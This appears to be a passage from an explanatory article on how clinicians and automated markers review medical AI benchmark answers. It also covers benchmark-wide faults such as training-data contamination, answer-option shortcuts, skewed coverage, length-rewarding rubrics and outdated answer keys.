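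Models aren't ahead in every field. On the brain scan cases in Lan and colleagues' study, the best model passed 24.5% of the steps, and a board-certified radiation oncologist passed 91.7%. The oncologist had an easier task, with ten multiple-choice cases, but the gap is very wide.

The usual defense of using weaker reviewers is that checking can be easier than answering. In medicine this is true when a step can be compared with something outside the reviewer's own judgment. A reviewer who couldn't make the diagnosis can still catch the invented AFP result by searching the case for it, check an LDL value with a calculator, or check a dose in a drug reference.

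The reply fails when checking an answer takes the same skill as producing it. A reviewer who can't see a subtle fracture can't tell whether the model described it correctly. Similarly, a reviewer has to think of a diagnosis to notice that it is missing from a list. Weighing conflicting evidence also takes the same skill, and the neuroradiologists' low agreement on final summaries suggests that reviewers have little to check a summary against. If the correlation in Jin and colleagues' study reflects skill, it is also evidence against the reply, because reviewers who were worse at answering were worse at checking even when they had the official explanation.

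### What might help reviewers find more

Marking each step separately makes it harder to skim past a bad one and shows where the reasoning went wrong, but it takes time. M. and colleagues estimate that their project took 1,000 hours, including preparing the cases, which is over an hour for each reading of an answer. Mistakes in marking also add up if an answer has to pass every step. A reviewer who is right about 95% of steps will make at least one mistake in about 40% of ten-step explanations.

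Step marking also doesn't catch omissions unless someone first lists the steps that should be there. Wang and colleagues did this with a library of correct formulas, and Lan and colleagues with a list of required facts for each answer. With such a list, the reviewer can check whether each item is present instead of having to think of what is missing. A clinician has to write the list or check that it is correct.

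The evidence is best for references, given how much they improved physicians' own answers. The second panel in Johannesburg shows that they should include the patient's full record. But an official explanation can mislead reviewers when it is wrong, or make a valid alternative look like an error. As with answer keys, reviewers can reduce this risk by noting their objections before reading the explanation.

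Matching answers to specialists is sensible, but direct evidence for it is limited. Jin and colleagues matched every answer to a specialist, so they had no unmatched reviews for comparison. A simple test would have dermatologists and cardiologists mark the same skin and heart cases. Matching probably helps most with image descriptions and omissions, because reviewers can't look up what they failed to notice.

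Model-written critiques cost little and can already catch many errors. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 reached 75.4 out of 100 on a score that rewards catching faulty steps and penalises flagging sound ones. A much smaller model that the team trained for the task reached 86.6. It identified the first faulty step in 89.0% of explanations, but it missed nearly half the errors made by deleting a prerequisite and about a third of those made by removing a safety check. Models therefore seem to have trouble noticing omissions, as one would expect people to.

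Lan and colleagues used GPT-4o as an automated marker. The published rates imply that it flagged critical errors in 15 of the 60 steps, all of which both neuroradiologists had also flagged. But the neuroradiologists had flagged 31 and 28 steps, so GPT-4o missed about half of the steps each of them flagged. In this sample, a reviewer could trust its flags, but the lack of a flag was weak evidence that a step was free of critical errors.

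Other markers pass almost any answer that reads well. M. and colleagues gave four small models the correct diagnosis and asked them to score answers that their human reviewers had failed. The models passed between 47.9% and 100% of these answers. GPT-4o-mini, the strictest, passed only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the answers with poor differential reasoning, so it could check a diagnosis against the one it was given but was almost useless for judging the reasoning.

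The model that writes the critique should also come from a different developer than the model that wrote the answer. When Lan and colleagues had three models grade the same 52 answers by GPT-5.4, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 32.7%, while Google's and Anthropic's models each passed 15.4%. The sample is small, and GPT-4o may have been more lenient overall, but its pass rate was closer to the other two on answers written by Google's and Anthropic's models.

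A critique can help physicians only if it flags errors they would have missed. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages, physicians caught about a third of the errors. If a critique flagged half of the errors, regardless of which ones the physicians had caught, and they accepted every correct warning, they would catch two thirds in total. They would catch fewer if the critique missed the same omissions as they did, or if they read an explanation less carefully because it had drawn no warnings. As with another reviewer's notes, physicians should read the critique only after recording their own verdict. This order also makes it possible to count how many more errors they catch with the critique and how many sound steps it leads them to reject.

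## Faults that checking questions one by one cannot reveal

A benchmark can give a misleading score even if every question is sound. The questions may have been in the model's training data, or the model may pick the right option from cues in the wording. The questions may cover too little of medicine, the points for good criteria may add up to a bad score, and medical advice may change after the review. Reviewers who read one question at a time can't see these faults, because the evidence isn't in the question.

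### Questions the model has seen before

Developers train language models on text from the web, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. A model that has memorised an answer gets the mark whether or not it could have worked the answer out.

Researchers can look for signs that a model saw test questions during training by comparing its scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) did this for OpenAI's o1-preview, using 143 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's training data ended in October 2023, according to the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). The model included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities for 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of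 the later ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that memory didn't help. Judging from the percentages, only 34 of the cases came from after the cutoff. With so few, the true advantage on older cases could plausibly be as large as 23 percentage points. Researchers would need more than 700 cases on each side of the cutoff to reliably detect a real gap of six points, but the journal published only about 40 suitable cases a year.

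Brodeur and colleagues also used six cases that researchers have never released, to keep them out of training data. o1-preview's median score on these was 97%, which is hard to explain by memorization. Keeping questions private guards well against memorization, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for defects. Anyone can inspect new public questions, such as those in *LiveClin*, but these stay out of training data only until developers train the next models.

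Altering old questions takes less work than writing new ones. For DyReMe, a Chinese diagnostic benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used software to rewrite existing cases as messages from patients and add a distraction, such as a wrong self-diagnosis. In their example, a patient with high blood pressure and headaches has a phaeochromocytoma, a rare hormone-producing tumour. The altered version keeps these symptoms, but the patient also suspects a bump on the kidney and asks for medicine.

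GPT-5 averaged 73.8% on three older benchmarks and 67.7% on DyReMe. The other models' accuracy also fell, by 8% to 15% of its original value. But DyReMe's muddled messages are harder to diagnose than tidy cases, so the drop doesn't show that the models had memorised the originals. Another method, which mostly rewords the questions, left GPT-5's accuracy almost unchanged at 74.3%, which suggests that the model didn't rely heavily on remembering exact wording. It may still have recognised the reworded cases, and only new cases of similar difficulty could rule that out.

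Altered questions also need their own expert review. High blood pressure and headaches are so common that a doctor would have no good reason to diagnose a phaeochromocytoma from them alone. If the actual altered questions give as little information as this simplified example, they are defective.

### Right answers from the wrong cues

A shortcut is a cue that lets a person or model choose the right option without the medical knowledge the question is supposed to test. Examining boards already look for cues that help people, but language models may pick up patterns that no human reviewer would notice.

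A simple test is to show a model only the answer options. Griot and colleagues tried this with their questions about the Glianorex, an organ they invented. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right option 46.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing and 70.1% when it saw the whole question. One of its explanations was that very specific answers are often correct in exams when the other choices are generic. The options it chose weren't significantly longer or shorter than the others, so length wasn't the cue.

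Language models wrote those questions, so they may contain more of these patterns than real exams do. But Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, found a similar result with questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU, where three strong models typically got 40% to 50% right from the options alone. This may be partly because the models had trained on some of the questions and recognised their options.

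Cues help a model only on questions it can't otherwise solve, so they affect an ordinary score less than these figures suggest. Suppose a model scores 90% on a four-option test. If it picks at random on the questions it can't solve, it must be able to solve about 87% of the test. If cues let it get 45% of those questions right, it can solve only about 82%. Ignoring the cues would therefore overstate the share it can solve by about five points, which could change a ranking but doesn't explain the high score.

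In their main experiment, Cocchieri and colleagues gave 11 models each question in its original format and six variants. The variants moved the right answer to position D, removed the option letters, replaced the letters with Roman numerals, asked for the three wrong options, replaced the right option with "None of the provided options", or removed the options. GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across the seven formats but got only 58.0% of the questions right in all of them.

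The experiment didn't include paraphrases of the questions, so it doesn't show whether harmless rewording changes the model's answers. Most of the drop comes from a single format. GPT-5-mini scored between 81% and 91% in six formats and 64.1% in the "none of the provided options" version. The combined score counts only questions the model answered correctly in all seven formats, so it can't be higher than 64.1%.

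That change is harmless only if the remaining options are plainly wrong. One question asks what a heart muscle cell needs to relax, and the answer is for calcium to leave. The other options have calcium or sodium flowing in, so "none" is correct once the original answer is removed. In the Addison's disease question, removing "start treatment" would leave the ACTH test, a reasonable choice that would be marked wrong. Exams often ask for the best of several partly right options, and this change makes such questions invalid.

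Some of the inconsistency is also due to chance, because each model answered each version only once, and reasoning models can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Asking a model the original question seven times would show how much of the inconsistency is due to the format. GPT-5-mini did worst on MedMCQA, where it answered 39.1% of questions correctly in all seven formats. MedMCQA has many garbled questions, so inconsistent answers may help identify defective ones.

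### Whether the questions represent medicine

Reviewers can approve every question in a benchmark without noticing that the mix of medical fields is wrong. Suppose 80% of the questions are on internal medicine, where a model scores 95%, and 10% each are on surgery and psychiatry, where it scores 70%. Its overall score is 90%. With equal numbers of questions from each field, it would be about 78%.

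A benchmark that covers many subjects can still have gaps. *MedMCQA* spans 2,400 topics in 21 subjects, but all its questions come from Indian entrance exams. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their cases cover only internal and emergency medicine, and that results on tidy cases written for teaching may overstate how well a model would do with messy records. Benchmark builders can find such gaps by counting questions by specialty, country and type of task, then comparing the totals with the model's intended work. The organisations that run the US licensing exam publish an outline of each topic's share of the questions, and benchmark builders could do the same.

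Some critics think that even a perfectly balanced set of exam questions would lack construct validity, meaning that it would not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. Griot and colleagues argue that multiple-choice exams reward pattern recognition and test-taking skill, and so may overstate clinical ability. The question writer has also done some of the doctor's work already by selecting the relevant facts and including the right answer among the options. Griot and colleagues want clinical trials of specific uses, such as a trial of whether a model's advice on intravenous feeding reduces deaths among hospital patients with neck cancer.

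There is some evidence that exam results don't carry over fully to other tasks. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a study in which Gemini led on licensing-exam questions with 97.4% but scored 79.3% on open-ended health conversations, where GPT led with 88.0%. OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, scored 89.6% on the exam questions and 62.6% on the conversations. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 21 models that did well on final diagnoses but were weaker at listing alternatives and handling uncertainty.

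The usual reply is that exams still measure knowledge a doctor needs. Cocchieri and colleagues call multiple-choice results a "necessary—though not sufficient" basis for assessing medical knowledge. A model that doesn't know the treatment for a severe allergic reaction can't give safe advice about one. The results EMARKETER describes also support this reply, because all three general-purpose models beat both specialised tools on the exam and in the conversations. Even a low exam score should be interpreted with some care, though, since smaller models in *ReMedQA* often did better without answer options.

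Both sides can be right because they are mostly arguing about different claims. A high exam score is good evidence that a model knows a lot of medicine but poor evidence that it can do a doctor's job. The second claim often appears in publicity. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected to a press release saying that o1 had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The model had listed possible diagnoses as a second opinion and hadn't made decisions or managed patients.

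### When good criteria add up to a bad score

The most quoted result from Brodeur and colleagues comes from five cases about managing patients, including deciding which tests to order and which drugs to start. o1-preview's median score was 89%. Physicians who could use reference works and the internet, but not a language model, had a median of 34%.

Allen Li (2026) argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring rule inflates this gap. One question about unexplained weight loss has 22 items worth 19 points in total, and an answer loses no points for listing unnecessary or wrong tests. A long list can therefore score higher than a short, well-chosen one.

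A made-up example shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten useful tests. A doctor orders five of them and nothing else, and scores five. A model lists 30 tests, including nine of the useful ones, and scores nine. If the rubric also deducted a quarter of a point for each unnecessary test, the model would score 3.75, less than the doctor. The ten criteria are medically sound under either rule, so reviewers who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

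The rubrics come from an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, which includes one case in full. A 72-year-old woman has brief episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, after gallbladder surgery. One question asks whether to start full-dose blood thinners and what would influence the decision. Of the question's nine points, two are for deciding to start and seven are for naming factors such as the patient's preference and her stroke risk score. The rubric also caps the points for some lists. In another question on the same case, an answer can earn at most two points in total for suggesting an echocardiogram, checking electrolytes or looking for other triggers.

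Brodeur and colleagues don't appear to have replied to Li directly, but Goh and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the later study, had already defended the design. They wrote that many clinical exams don't penalise wrong answers either, and that they had limited the points per question to reward appropriate answers over exhaustive ones. These limits help only partly, because a longer list is still more likely to reach the maximum and loses no points for wrong answers.

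Goh and colleagues also found that physicians who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those who didn't, and 3.7 points higher after an adjustment for answer length. Length may therefore explain over 40% of the gap. The preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), had acknowledged that the GPT-4 group might have done better "merely through verbosity alone", but the adjustment makes that less likely.

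o1-preview's lead over physicians was much larger, at an estimated 48 points. In the trial, each extra 100 characters went with about 0.3 more points. At that rate, o1-preview would have needed about 16,000 extra characters per case, which seems too many for length to be the whole explanation. But a bare list of tests can earn more points per character than a doctor's prose, so this calculation doesn't settle the matter. The physicians also had only an hour for up to five cases, which limited how much they could write.

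Li's most striking example comes from another experiment in the same study, in which o1-preview listed more than 30 tests for a patient with Crohn's disease, including a bone marrow biopsy. Graders rated the plan "helpful", the middle of three marks. The model had suggested the biopsy only if other findings pointed to leukaemia, so the plan was less reckless than Li implies, but it would still be little help to a doctor deciding which test to order first.

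A study by Brodeur and colleagues provides better evidence that the model has some real advantage. They gave o1 and two physicians the records of 76 emergency patients and cut every list to at most five diagnoses. Graders didn't know who had written which list. At the first assessment, o1 included the right diagnosis or a very close one for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. The study tested only diagnosis, so it can't show how large the gap in management would be under a fairer rule.

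Benchmark builders can check a scoring rule before release by writing an answer that lists every common diagnostic test and gives no reasons. If that answer outscores a specialist's focused one, the rule needs a penalty for unnecessary tests or a limit on their number. Graders could re-mark the existing answers to the disputed cases under the revised rule.

### Answers that go out of date

An answer key that is correct when reviewed can be wrong a year later because medical advice has changed. In 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the age at which people at average risk should start bowel cancer screening from 50 to 45. Suppose a question written in 2020 asks when a healthy 46-year-old should start, and its key is 50, as the task force then advised. A model that gives the current advice would now be marked wrong, while one that gives the old advice would be marked right.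 The American Cancer Society had already recommended 45 in 2018, so even in 2020 the right answer depended on whose advice the examiners followed.

It isn't clear how fast answer keys go out of date. Physicians who relabelled MedQA four years after it came out found wrong keys, from any cause, for 2.9% of questions. This suggests that fewer than 1% of keys go out of date each year, unless the physicians accepted many outdated ones. At 0.5% a year, about six of the 1,273 keys would go out of date each year, or about 38 over six years.

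Outdated answers are easier to find if the builder records when someone last checked each answer, which guideline and edition support it, and which country it applies to. When a guideline changes, the builder can then look up every question that relies on it instead of rereading the whole benchmark.

Scheduled re-review catches changes that these records miss. Anatomy questions may need review only every few years, while questions on drugs, screening and vaccines should probably be reviewed every year. Zhang and colleagues plan to update DyReMe every six months and release each version separately. If the builder has kept the models' answers, a program can re-mark them using the new answer keys. Replacing old questions also reduces the chance that models have seen the questions before, but clinicians have to review every replacement.

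### Which check finds which fault

Most of these checks use the whole benchmark or the models' answers instead of another reading of each question.

| Fault | What a reviewer of single questions can't see | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior exposure | What the model saw in training | Compare scores on old questions with scores on private or new ones of similar difficulty |
| Shortcuts | Patterns in the options that a model can use | Hide the question, or remove the options, and test the model again |
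| Poor coverage | The mix of specialties, countries and tasks | Count the questions of each kind and compare the mix with the intended use |
| Exam skill without clinical skill | How the model performs outside exams | Test it on open-ended clinical work, then in trials with patients |
| Bad scoring rule | How the points add up over a whole answer | Score a padded list against a specialist's focused answer |
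| Outdated key | Guideline changes after the review | Record the source and date of each key, and review the keys again on a schedule |
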